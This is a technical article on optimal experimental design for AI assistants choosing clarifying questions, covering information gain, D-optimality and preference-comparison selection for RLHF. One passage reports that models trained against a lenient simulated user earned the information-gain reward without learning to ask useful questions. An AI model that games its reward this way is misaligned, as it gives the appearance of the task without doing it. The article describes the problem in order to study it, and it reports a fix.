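# Optimal experimental design for AI systems that ask clarifying questions

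## Treating a question as an experiment

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose observations before making them. A chemist who can run a reaction only twelve times has to pick twelve temperatures, and some sets of twelve will reveal much more than others. Because the choice comes before the data, it has to rest on a model of what the data might look like. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) names two ingredients of every design problem, an experiment that is the source of data and a statistical model that simulates what candidate experiments might produce. It uses the word "experiment" broadly, to include arranging a network of sensors or planning the route of an aircraft that carries instruments.

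In that loose sense, a question to a person is also an experiment. The answer is data the asker does not yet have, and getting it takes some effort. Researchers who build AI assistants have adopted this idea because people's instructions leave out a great deal, and an assistant that is unsure what they want has to decide whether to ask and what to ask.

The overseer is the person or group whose wishes the system should carry out and who answers its questions, such as a user typing a request. The goal is what the overseer wants done. An instruction usually fits several goals, so the system can either act on its best guess and risk doing the wrong thing, sometimes irreversibly, or ask and take up the overseer's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, put both risks on one scale, with a cost function that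 covers reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action. They also point out that a user can often correct the assistant afterwards without being asked, and where corrections are easy, asking beforehand may gain nothing. The system therefore has to choose among questions that take about the same effort to answer but may differ enormously in how useful their answers are, and compare the best of them with not asking.

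### The shared drive

A small example makes the choice concrete. A user tells an assistant to tidy a shared drive, and the instruction leaves two things open.

The first is whether the user wants the files sorted by date or by client. The assistant considers the two equally likely, and switching between them later takes no effort.

The drive also holds old drafts. They are disposable with probability 0.9, and someone still needs them with probability 0.1. Deleting them is worth +10 if they are disposable and −50 if someone needs them. Leaving them is worth 0 in either case.

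Whether a colleague needs the drafts is strictly a fact about the office, but it determines what the user would want done with them, so it can count as part of the goal. If the two unknowns are independent, the assistant has four possible goals to consider. "By date, drafts disposable" and "by client, drafts disposable" each have probability 0.45, and the two goals in which someone needs the drafts each have probability 0.05.

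The assistant has thought of three questions:

- **Q1:** Is this odd note in the top folder clutter? (The user has no view about the note and would answer at random.)
- **Q2:** Should the files go by date or by client?
- **Q3:** Does anyone still need the old drafts?

The user will answer Q2 and Q3 correctly. The assistant may also ask nothing and start work.

### The parts of the experiment

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in five parts: a design the experimenter controls, an outcome that is random until the experiment has run, an unknown the experimenter wants to learn about, a prior over that unknown, and a simulator that gives the chance of each outcome for each value of the unknown. Each part has a counterpart in a conversation.

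| In an experiment | In a conversation | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | The goal | Sorting order, and what to do with the drafts |
| Prior | Beliefs about the goal before asking | 0.5 and 0.5 for the order; 0.9 and 0.1 for the drafts |
| Design | The question | Q1, Q2 or Q3 |
| Outcome | The answer | "By client" |
| Simulator, or likelihood | The answer model | Random for Q1, correct for Q2 and Q3 |
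| Posterior | Beliefs after the answer | Revised probabilities for the four goals |
| Later decision | The action | Sort the files; delete or leave the drafts |

Recent work on language models uses this correspondence literally. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant tries to find out which product a customer wants. The experiment is a question in plain English, a data point is a question with its answer, and the hypotheses are products, such as different brands of shampoo. The system queries a language model to get the probability of an answer given a product. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also write the user's possible intents as sentences, and they treat the opening request as the first evidence about which one is true.

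The system's hypothesis space is the set of goals to which it gives any probability. In the shared drive example, it contains four goals. A user who wants the drafts moved to an archive folder has a goal outside this space, and none of the three questions would reveal that goal unless the user volunteered it.

The answer model is the system's assumption about how likely each answer is, given a goal and a question. It is probably the least certain entry in the table, because it depends on assumptions about how people talk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build theirs by prompting a language model with a hypothetical intent and letting it reply as the user would. In their tests, they made this model different from the simulator standing in for the real user, because a perfect model of the user would make the assistant's task too easy. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information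 Gain* (2026) reports a related problem in training. The method rewards a model for questions whose answers make the user's true goal look more likely, while a simulated user supplies the answers. If the simulated user reveals the goal even when the question is vague, the model tends to earn the reward without learning to ask sensible questions. The remedy was a stricter simulated user that reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant.

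Rainforth and colleagues note that the prior is usually assumed to be independent of the design. Of the assumptions carried over from the laboratory, this one fits questions least well, because a question can change a person's mind, whereas choosing a temperature does not change the chemistry. Someone who had never thought about folder order may form a preference on hearing Q2, and the standard mathematics does not account for that unless the modeller extends it.

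When a conversation has several rounds, each new question can take account of all the answers so far. Rainforth and colleagues call this adaptive design, in which the posterior after one outcome serves as the prior for the next. They consider it usually more effective than fixing every design in advance. Fixing designs in advance can still be useful, for instance when an organisation wants to send a batch of questions to many paid annotators at once.

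The table does not yet include a design criterion, the score the system uses to rank candidate questions before asking one. Three criteria are in common use. D-optimal design reduces the joint uncertainty about a model's parameters. Expected information gain is the average fall in uncertainty about a chosen unknown. Value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome of the system's best action.

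### Measuring and revising uncertainty

These scores need a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is entropy. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The sorting order is at even odds, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit. The entropy for the drafts is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so the assistant is less than half as uncertain about them as about the sorting order. Since the two are independent, their entropies add, and the assistant's uncertainty about the whole goal is about 1.47 bits. The formula uses only probabilities, so the −50 for deleting something a colleague needs doesn't affect the result.

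Bayes' rule says how an answer should change the probabilities:

P(goal | answer) = P(answer | goal) × P(goal) / P(answer).

The first factor on the right is the answer model and the second is the prior. The denominator is the overall probability of the answer, averaged over all the goals in the hypothesis space. Suppose, departing from the example for a moment, that the user replies to Q3 from memory with "I don't think so". Say the user would give this reply with probability 0.8 if the drafts are disposable, and with probability 0.2 if a colleague needs them. The probability that someone needs them then falls from 0.1 to

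(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

A different guess about how careful the user is would have given a different number from the same four words. Under this rule, a goal with a prior probability of zero also stays at zero whatever the overseer answers, and this matters a good deal for assistants.

### Asking people to compare

Many systems learn what people want by showing them two options and asking which is better. On the shared drive the assistant might show two folder layouts side by side. For this kind of question the standard answer model is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a reward r and makes the chance of preferring one option depend on the difference:

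P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the overseer picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73. A difference of 3 raises this to about 0.95, and with no difference the probability is 0.5. The unit of reward therefore determines how noisy the answers are. Rewards in another unit, like the +10 and −50 of the drafts, would need rescaling before being used in the formula, because a raw difference of 10 would imply an overseer who almost never errs.

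Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). The review traces the model's use from psychometrics to the alignment of machine-learning systems with human preferences. It has become a common choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists of more than two items. The overseer in effect picks the best item, then the best of what remains, and so on, and an item's probability of being picked at each step grows with its reward.

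They also write the reward of an option as a weighted sum of its features. A folder layout might have features such as depth, number of folders and whether client names appear. The weights are the same for every option and unknown at the start. Learning what the overseer wants then means estimating these weights from noisy data, a problem statisticians studied long before anyone applied it to language models.

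### From polynomials to preferences

Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician who wrote a doctoral thesis at University College London under Karl Pearson, was the first person to work out optimal designs systematically. Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, asked how to place observations so that "a limited number of them may give the maximum amount of knowledge". Smith studied curve fitting, in which an experimenter measures a quantity at chosen points and fits a polynomial to the results. The fitted curve is more precise in some places than in others, so Smith looked for the placement of observations that makes the least precise place within the range as precise as possible.

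For a straight line, the best design puts half the measurements at each end of the range. With N measurements of variance σ², the variance of the fitted line is then at most 2σ²/N, whereas spreading them evenly would give 4σ²/N at the ends. For a polynomial of degree n, Smith showed that the maximum variance of the fitted curve cannot fall below (n + 1)σ²/N when all the measurements are equally precise. Smith also found the placements that reach this limit for every degree up to six, each using only n + 1 distinct points.

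Smith also saw that two clusters of observations at the ends, though ideal for fitting a straight line, can't show whether the relationship is straight, because there are no observations in the middle to reveal a bend. Smith therefore proposed spreading observations evenly and adding extra clusters at the ends, which gives up some precision in return for a check on the model. The statistician Sharon Lohr regards this as the start of robust experimental design. Lohr (2025), in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, also recounts that the 1918 paper went largely unnoticed for forty years, and that Smith left research and became a schoolteacher. Smith died two decades before the field began to grow quickly in the late 1950s, when Jack Kiefer gave the design criteria the letters still used today, such as the D in D-optimal.

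The other root is an information measure from Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of Information Provided by an Experiment*, which applied Claude Shannon's work on communication to experiments. The experimenter starts with a prior over the unknown, and the value of an experiment is the information it is expected to provide about that unknown. Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An assistant asked to tidy a drive instead wants knowledge in order to act, as did the decision theorists who developed value of information in the 1960s. For decades Lindley's measure required too much computation for most realistic models; Huan and colleagues credit its present popularity to faster computers and better algorithms.

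Both lines of work were eventually applied to the study of human preferences. One early step came from paired-comparison experiments, in which people judge items two at a time. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Paired comparison model*, E. E. M. van Berkum assumed that all the items have equal parameters, so that the errors behave as in an ordinary linear model and the classical theory applies, including D-optimality. The assumption is slightly odd in an experiment meant to discover people's preferences, but it gives a workable starting point.

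Robotics researchers used the information-based approach. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a robot learns what a person wants partly by asking which of two options they prefer. Volume removal, an established method for choosing the pairs, could produce questions that were hard to answer because the person found both options equally good or bad. Choosing pairs by information gain avoided this because it balances how much a correct answer would teach the robot against how confidently the person can give one. Mukherjee and colleagues applied the older, parameter-based approach to language models because good human annotation is expensive. Their method chooses in advance which lists of answers to show people, and how often, in order to estimate the preference model's weights as accurately as possible from a limited number of judgements.

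## D-optimal design: questions that pin down the parameters of a preference model

When a system models an overseer's preferences with a few unknown weights, it can choose the set of questions that minimizes the overall uncertainty in those weights. A D-optimal design is a set of questions that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers would determine the weights.

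On the shared drive, the assistant could describe each clean-up plan by two features. The first is 1 if the plan sorts the files by client and 0 if it sorts them by date. The second is 1 if the plan deletes the old drafts and 0 if it keeps them. The user's reward for a plan is a weighted sum of the two features, with unknown weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂). Each question compares two plans, and its feature vector z is the features of one plan minus those of the other. A question about sorting alone has z = (1, 0), and a question about the drafts alone has z = (0, 1).

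We start with a simple case in which the user answers with a number for how much better one plan is than the other. This number is the true difference in reward, θᵀz = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂, plus a random error of variance σ².

### From the information matrix to the determinant

The information matrix adds up one term for each question:

M = Σ z zᵀ.

With two features, z zᵀ is a two-by-two table with z₁² and z₂² on the diagonal and z₁z₂ in the other two cells. If the assistant estimates the weights by least squares, the covariance matrix of its errors is σ²M⁻¹, so more information means smaller errors.

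The weights that remain plausible after the answers form an ellipsoid around the estimate. The length of each axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of M and measures how much the questions reveal along that axis. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of these lengths, and det M is the product of the eigenvalues, so the volume is proportional to 1/√(det M). Maximizing det M therefore minimizes the volume.

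Suppose the assistant may ask four questions.

| Four questions | Diagonal of M | det M | Area of the ellipse (two and two = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about sorting | 4, 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Three about sorting, one about the drafts | 3, 1 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Two about each | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Two with z = (1, 1), two with z = (1, −1) | 4, 4 | 16 | 0.5 |

Four questions about sorting give no information about the drafts, so the ellipse stretches without limit in that direction. Among designs that ask about one feature at a time, the best asks two questions about each. The design in the last row does better still by varying both features in every question. It compares "by client, drafts deleted" with "by date, drafts kept", and "by client, drafts kept" with "by date, drafts deleted". Adding the two kinds of answer isolates the weight on sorting, and subtracting them isolates the weight on the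 drafts, so every answer contributes to both estimates. This works only if the effects of the two features are additive and the combined questions are no harder to answer.

The answers appear nowhere in M. In a linear model the assistant can therefore choose all four questions before hearing a single reply.

### A, E, G and the equivalence theorem

The determinant is one of several ways to reduce a matrix to a single score. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the estimated weights, which is proportional to the trace of M⁻¹. E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M, which shortens the longest axis of the ellipsoid. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predicted answers, that is, the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over all candidate questions.

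Smith's 1918 designs for fitted curves were G-optimal. In 1960 Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the G-optimal and D-optimal problems have the same solutions, provided a design may give any fraction of its questions to each candidate. Their equivalence theorem also shows that, with d parameters and N observations, the largest prediction variance at the optimum is dσ²/N. A straight line has two parameters, so its value is Smith's 2σ²/N.

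The theorem is useful in practice because G-optimality is awkward to optimise directly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) computes a D-optimal design to control the worst prediction error over all possible queries. Another advantage of D-optimality over A- and E-optimality is that changing a feature's units doesn't change the ranking of designs, because it multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant.

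Finding the best N questions exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so most methods add one question at a time. A standard identity makes each step cheap:

det(M + z zᵀ) = det M × (1 + zᵀM⁻¹z).

The best next question is the one whose answer the current estimates predict least precisely. After three questions about sorting and one about the drafts, another about sorting raises the determinant from 3 to 4, while another about the drafts raises it to 6. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that choosing questions greedily in this way reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible log-determinant when the starting matrix is large enough. In a linear model with Gaussian beliefs and errors, expected information gain ranks questions the same way as the log-determinant.

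### When the answer is a choice

People rarely put a number on how much better one option is. They pick one, and under the Bradley–Terry model they pick the first with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θᵀz). Estimating θ then amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put it in a survey for statisticians. Each question's contribution to the information matrix gains a weight:

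M = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

The weight is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 when the answer is 95% predictable, so it takes about five of these predictable questions to match one toss-up with the same z. The toss-up is more informative, even though its answer is the noisiest, because the curve that turns rewards into probabilities is steepest in the middle. A small change in the model's parameters therefore shifts the chance of each answer most when the options have similar rewards.

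*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies the same approach to a single pick from several options, which is the first step of the Plackett–Luce model.

Because of the weights, the system needs p to find the best questions, but p depends on the θ it is trying to learn. The answer to a question about deleting the drafts is nearly certain for a user who would hate to lose them and close to 50/50 for a user who barely cares, so the best design for one is poor for the other. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) traces this point to Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), who studied designs for the Bradley–Terry model that are optimal only for particular values of the unknown utilities.

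One way to choose questions without knowing θ is to drop the weight and treat the model as linear, as Mukherjee and colleagues did in 2024. The other is to ask some questions, estimate θ, recompute the weights and choose again. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two approaches in a simulation with five parameters and 1,000 answers chosen from 10,000 possible comparisons. Dropping the weight made the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix about eleven times larger, but raised the average distance from the true parameters only from 1.48 to 1.84. The determinant multiplies five variances together, so a large ratio of determinants usually corresponds to a modest difference in accuracy.

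Because of the weight p(1 − p), the criterion also favours near-ties, but only among pairs with equal feature differences. A choice between two identical plans is a toss-up but teaches nothing, because the feature difference z is zero. If the plans differ in a single feature and only the size of that difference can vary, z²p(1 − p) is largest when the rewards differ by about 2.4. The higher-reward plan then already has a 92% chance of being chosen.

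With several features, the most informative comparisons make the user trade a large difference in one feature against a large difference in another. If a user likes sorting by client but is nervous about losing the drafts, a choice between "by client, drafts deleted" and "by date, drafts kept" helps to estimate the relative size of the two weights. It is also a hard question, like those that volume removal could produce in robotics. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an undecided user is equally likely to pick either option, but a real person may pick whichever comes first, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

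### Choosing comparisons for training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses to the same prompt. They can generate far more pairs of responses than they can pay people to judge, so they have good reason to choose the pairs carefully. The features usually come from a language model with its last layer removed, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. θ is then the weights of a new last layer.

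*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version, ODPO, which computes the whole design before any labels are collected. The paper is theoretical, and shows that when the system picks the response with the highest estimated reward, its loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as d/√T, where T is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by constant or logarithmic factors.

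The proof assumes that T is at least d². For a model with 3,072 features, that means more than nine million comparisons, but Scheid and colleagues say datasets usually contain between 1,000 and 100,000. The guarantee is therefore a weak argument for using the method on datasets of the usual size.

The dual method of Liu and colleagues selects the comparison and the annotator together. It gives each annotator a reliability β for each type of topic. This β multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a question's weight becomes β²p(1 − p). A less reliable annotator can be more informative. If two responses differ by 3 in reward, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 95% of the time, and the weight is 0.045. An annotator with β = 2 almost always picks the better one, so the weight falls to 0.010.

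Liu and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language-model responses, from which they built 42,306 comparisons. They used 3,072 features from the model Gemma-7b-it and a budget of 5,000 labels. Each trained reward model then chose among two to four responses to a question. The table shows the average score people had given the chosen responses.

| Method of selection | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
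|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators by D-optimal design | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators by D-optimal design, comparisons at random | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons by D-optimal design, annotators at random | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Comparisons by the linear approximation, annotators at random | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Both at random | 68.71 | 69.27 |

The full method performed best, beating random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points at the two batch sizes. Using D-optimal design to choose only the comparisons did worse than random selection at both sizes, even though choosing comparisons is the criterion's main use. A plausible reason is that 5,000 answers are very few for 3,072 weights, so the design uses many of them on unusual directions that seldom affect which response wins.

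Schlaginhaufen and colleagues applied the criterion to an agent that learns by acting. Their method repeatedly draws a random set of plausible reward weights and trains a policy for it, so that the agent produces varied behaviour to compare. It collects pairs of trajectories until the determinant has grown by a set factor, then greedily selects which pairs to ask about. It stops selecting early if a few well-chosen pairs, possibly with repeats, give as large a determinant as asking about every pair once.

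Over ten runs of a simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart, the method performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The variant with optimal design needed the fewest questions. The baseline used the true reward 4,915,200 times, while the new methods used at most 150 preference questions. Experimental design accounts for little of that gap, because the variants without it also stayed within 150. The answers to the preference questions came from the task's reward function rather than from people.

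Other researchers have applied the criterion to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one serves as the reward. In 2025, Kveton and colleagues proposed a D-optimal method for DPO with worst-case guarantees on how accurately it estimates reward differences.

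### Is the smallest ellipsoid the right target?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong objectives. If the purpose of a reward model is to identify the better of two responses, only the sign of the reward difference matters. Suppose the confidence interval for that difference runs from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.4 to 0.6 for another. D- and G-optimal methods, which are based on interval width, would tend to ask about the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule scores each pair by taking half the interval's width and subtracting the size of the estimated difference. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the system asks about the second.

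They prove that the saving can be large. Their example has d separate features, all with weight 1 except one with a small weight ε. A greedy G-optimal method spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get the sign of every weight right, while the new rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy method needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

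On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, using fixed features from a small Gemma 2 model and averaging over 50 runs with batches of 50 comparisons, the new rule led to more accurate predictions of people's choices than five other methods. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to their D-optimal baseline not using the answers, but their formula for it contains the current estimate of θ, which depends on the answers. Either way, a stall would follow from their argument, because questions about pairs whose winner is no longer in doubt still increase the determinant.

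The case against D-optimal design is weaker in their other tests. When the trained reward models chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges, the new rule's advantage over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. In a synthetic test, asking only about the closest pair did much worse than every other method. The close pairs all lay along similar directions, so this approach left the remaining directions almost unexplored. Even when the aim is to settle close calls, questions need to be spread across directions, which the determinant rewards.

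### Fixed features, equal directions and open questions

These methods require the features to be fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if the features cannot express what people want, the estimated rewards will be systematically biased, and choosing questions by D-optimality does not remove the bias. It can even hide the problem, as when all the observations used to fit a straight line are at its two ends and cannot show whether the true relationship curves between them. On the shared drive, a user who wants the drafts archived has a preference that neither feature describes.

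In practice, developers often train the whole reward model, so the features change as it learns. A common workaround is to replace z with the gradient of the reward difference at the current parameters, which is a local approximation. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks. Another option is a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution over the whole reward function rather than over a list of weights. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) chooses comparisons by the expected one-step increase in a log-determinant, but calls the resemblance to D-optimal design only an analogy. The method still needs a measure of how similar two options are.

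The determinant also treats every direction alike. In the table of four questions, the design that asks about one feature at a time splits the questions evenly between the sorting order, which is easy to change later, and the drafts, where a mistake carries a penalty of 50. Liu and colleagues defend this equal treatment by arguing that a poorly known direction anywhere in θ can lead to the wrong ranking of responses. That is reasonable when nobody knows which choices the reward model will be used for. But an assistant about to tidy one particular drive knows which choices it has to make, so it would do better to ask more about the drafts.

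Han and colleagues take a step in that direction for DPO. They generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and choose the pairs that most improve the trained model's performance, rather than the accuracy of its parameters. Their criterion uses a trace instead of a determinant and gives more weight to the parameter directions that affect that performance. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. In their experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's preference data, their designs needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

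For an assistant that asks questions in plain English, the most serious obstacle is that such questions have no natural feature vector. The difference between two folder layouts can serve as z, but "Is there anything here I should leave alone?" doesn't offer two options to compare. A language model could turn the wording into a list of numbers, but those numbers would describe the sentence. The calculation depends on how the answer would vary with the user's wishes, which only an answer model can supply.

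## Expected information gain: questions that reduce uncertainty most

A system can calculate a question's expected information gain using only its beliefs about the goal and a model of how the user will answer. It doesn't need a feature vector, so it can score "Is there anything here I should leave alone?" as easily as a choice between two folder layouts.

### Two forms of the same quantity

Write G for the unknown goal and g for one possible goal, and A for the answer to a question q and a for one possible answer. The definition is

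gain(q) = H(G) − Σₐ P(a | q) H(G | a, q).

To compute a question's expected information gain, the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule for each possible answer and calculates the entropy that would remain. It then averages these entropies, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtracts the average from the entropy of its current beliefs.

The same number has another form:

gain(q) = H(A | q) − Σ_g P(g) H(A | g, q).

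H(A | q) is the predictive entropy, the system's uncertainty about the answer it will get. The sum is the answer noise, the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the system already knew the goal.

The two forms are equal because of Bayes' rule. The fall in entropy is the average of log₂ [P(g | a) / P(g)] over all pairs of a goal g and an answer a. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(a | g) / P(a). Substituting it and splitting the logarithm gives the average of −log₂ P(a), which is the predictive entropy, minus the average of −log₂ P(a | g), which is the answer noise. This difference is the mutual information between goal and answer.

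Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) that calculating expected information gain from the entropies of answers usually takes much less computation than calculating it from the entropies of posteriors. With 200 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, a system using posteriors has to compute 400 of them and the entropy of each. A system using answers needs only its current beliefs and the entropies of the answers, and the entropy of a yes-or-no answer depends on a single probability.

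The computational saving is trivial with only four goals, as in the shared drive example. It is large when the unknown is a long list of weights or a whole reward function, because each posterior may need its own lengthy approximation, and estimates of its entropy from samples tend to be biased. Either way, the system needs the probability of each answer given each goal, which some assistants estimate with a language model.

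### Unpredictable and informative answers

The table scores the shared-drive questions in bits. In the last row, the user answers Q3 wrongly 10% of the time, whatever the truth.

| Question | Predictive entropy | Answer noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: is the odd note clutter? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q2: by date or by client? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3: does anyone need the drafts? | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
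| Q3 with 10% errors | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |

Q2 is the better question, but an assistant that chose the question with the least predictable answer would have no reason to prefer it, because the answers to Q1 and Q2 are equally hard to predict. The user answers Q1 at random whatever their goal, so the answer gives the assistant no information about the goal. The answer to Q2 is unpredictable only because the assistant doesn't know the goal, so hearing it removes one bit of uncertainty about the goal.

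Errors make the answer to Q3 both less predictable and less informative. The two replies also have very different effects. A "no" lowers the probability that someone needs the drafts from 0.1 to about 0.012 and leaves 0.095 bits of entropy. A "yes" raises it to 0.5 and leaves 1 bit, more than the 0.469 bits the assistant started with. A single answer can therefore increase uncertainty, although expected information gain is never negative. Since a "yes" has probability 0.18, the expected remaining entropy is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 0.258 bits, and the expected information gain is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

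Ranking questions by predictive entropy alone, a method called maximum entropy sampling, gives the same order as ranking them by information gain when the answer noise is the same for every question. Huan and colleagues give the example of measurements with additive noise that does not depend on the design. People's answers rarely satisfy this condition. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which maximum entropy sampling, applied to classification, kept selecting cases near the boundary between classes or in regions where the labels were mostly noise. Their method selects questions on which individual hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions.

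Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, used a simulation to compare ways of choosing questions. Simulated people chose, with some randomness, between pairs of lotteries, and the system had to work out which of four economic theories each person followed. Choosing the question with the highest predictive entropy did significantly worse than choosing at random, while choosing by information gain did better than random.

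The advantage of information gain depends on having a reasonable estimate of the answer noise. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared information gain with a cruder rule. They trained several neural networks to predict which of two recorded behaviours a person would prefer, then asked about the pairs on which the networks' votes were most evenly split. This rule ignores how confident each network is. If half the networks give option A a 51% chance and the other half give it 49%, the vote is tied, but the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits. Yet voting among separately trained networks gave the best results overall, possibly because a handful of networks approximates a posterior poorly, so their predicted probabilities were unreliable.

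A question's score also depends on which unknown the system wants to resolve. In the shared-drive example, the table treats the sorting order and the drafts together as the unknown. If the assistant wants to know only about the drafts, Q2 scores 0 and Q3 still scores 0.469. Huan and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with a simulated pollutant that spreads from an unknown source. The best position for a single sensor differs markedly depending on whether the goal is to locate the source or to predict the later concentration at a given point. When the unknown is the whole goal, Q2 scores more than twice as high as Q3, even though a mistake about the drafts is far more serious. This is the main objection to treating all information as equally valuable.

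### D-optimal design as a special case

In a linear model with Gaussian beliefs and errors, the gain has a simple formula. Suppose the system's prior over d weights is Gaussian with covariance matrix Γ, and each answer is a number with Gaussian error of variance σ². The entropy of the prior is

½ log₂ [(2πe)^d det Γ].

The posterior is also Gaussian. Its covariance matrix Γ_post satisfies

Γ_post⁻¹ = Γ⁻¹ + M / σ²,

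where M is the information matrix of the chosen questions. Subtracting the two entropies cancels the constants and leaves

gain = ½ log₂ (det Γ / det Γ_post) = ½ log₂ det(I + ΓM / σ²).

The questions affect the expected information gain only through det Γ_post, the determinant of the posterior covariance, so the design with the largest gain is the one with the smallest determinant. Statisticians call this Bayesian D-optimal design.

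The four designs compared for the shared drive in Section 2 can also be ranked by expected information gain. If each weight has prior variance 1 and the errors have variance 1, four questions about sorting gain ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits, three about sorting and one about the drafts gain 1.5 bits, two about each gain 1.58, and the four combined questions gain 2.32. The order is the same as in Section 2, but the design that ignores the drafts no longer scores zero, because the prior already contains some information about the weight on the drafts. As the prior becomes vaguer, it contributes less, and the ranking approaches that of ordinary D-optimal design.

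For a single question with feature vector z, the formula becomes ½ log₂ (1 + zᵀΓz / σ²). In this model, the answer noise is the same for every question, so the most informative question is the one with the least predictable answer. This no longer holds under the Bradley–Terry model, where the noise varies from question to question. Expected information gain then averages over the system's beliefs about the weights, so it does not need the single guess at the weights that D-optimal design requires.

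### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal, the method that gave robots questions too close for people to answer, aims to eliminate as much of the space of possible reward functions as it can with each answer. For a question whose answers have predictive probabilities P(a), the expected amount removed is

1 − Σ P(a)².

The volume removal score uses only the predictive probabilities, so it has the same limitation as predictive entropy. On the shared drive, Q1 and Q2 both score 0.5, and Q3 scores 0.18. A system using this score would rank the questions about the odd note and the sorting order equally, and both above the question about the drafts. If the user answers Q3 wrongly 10% of the time, its score rises to 0.295.

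Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to some questions that can teach the robot nothing. With K options, the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and a question with K identical options reaches that limit because the person is equally likely to pick any of them. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because it is hard to optimise, so search methods tend to settle on other questions that happen to be more informative.

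Even when the options in a question differ, they may be too similar for a person to judge. In one example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the person's ideal. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the range in half. If people prefer the speed closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 divides the range at the same point, and most people could answer it confidently. The two questions have the same predictive entropy, but the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 has much more answer noise. Information gain subtracts that noise from the predictive entropy, so it favours the easier question without a separate rule for ease.

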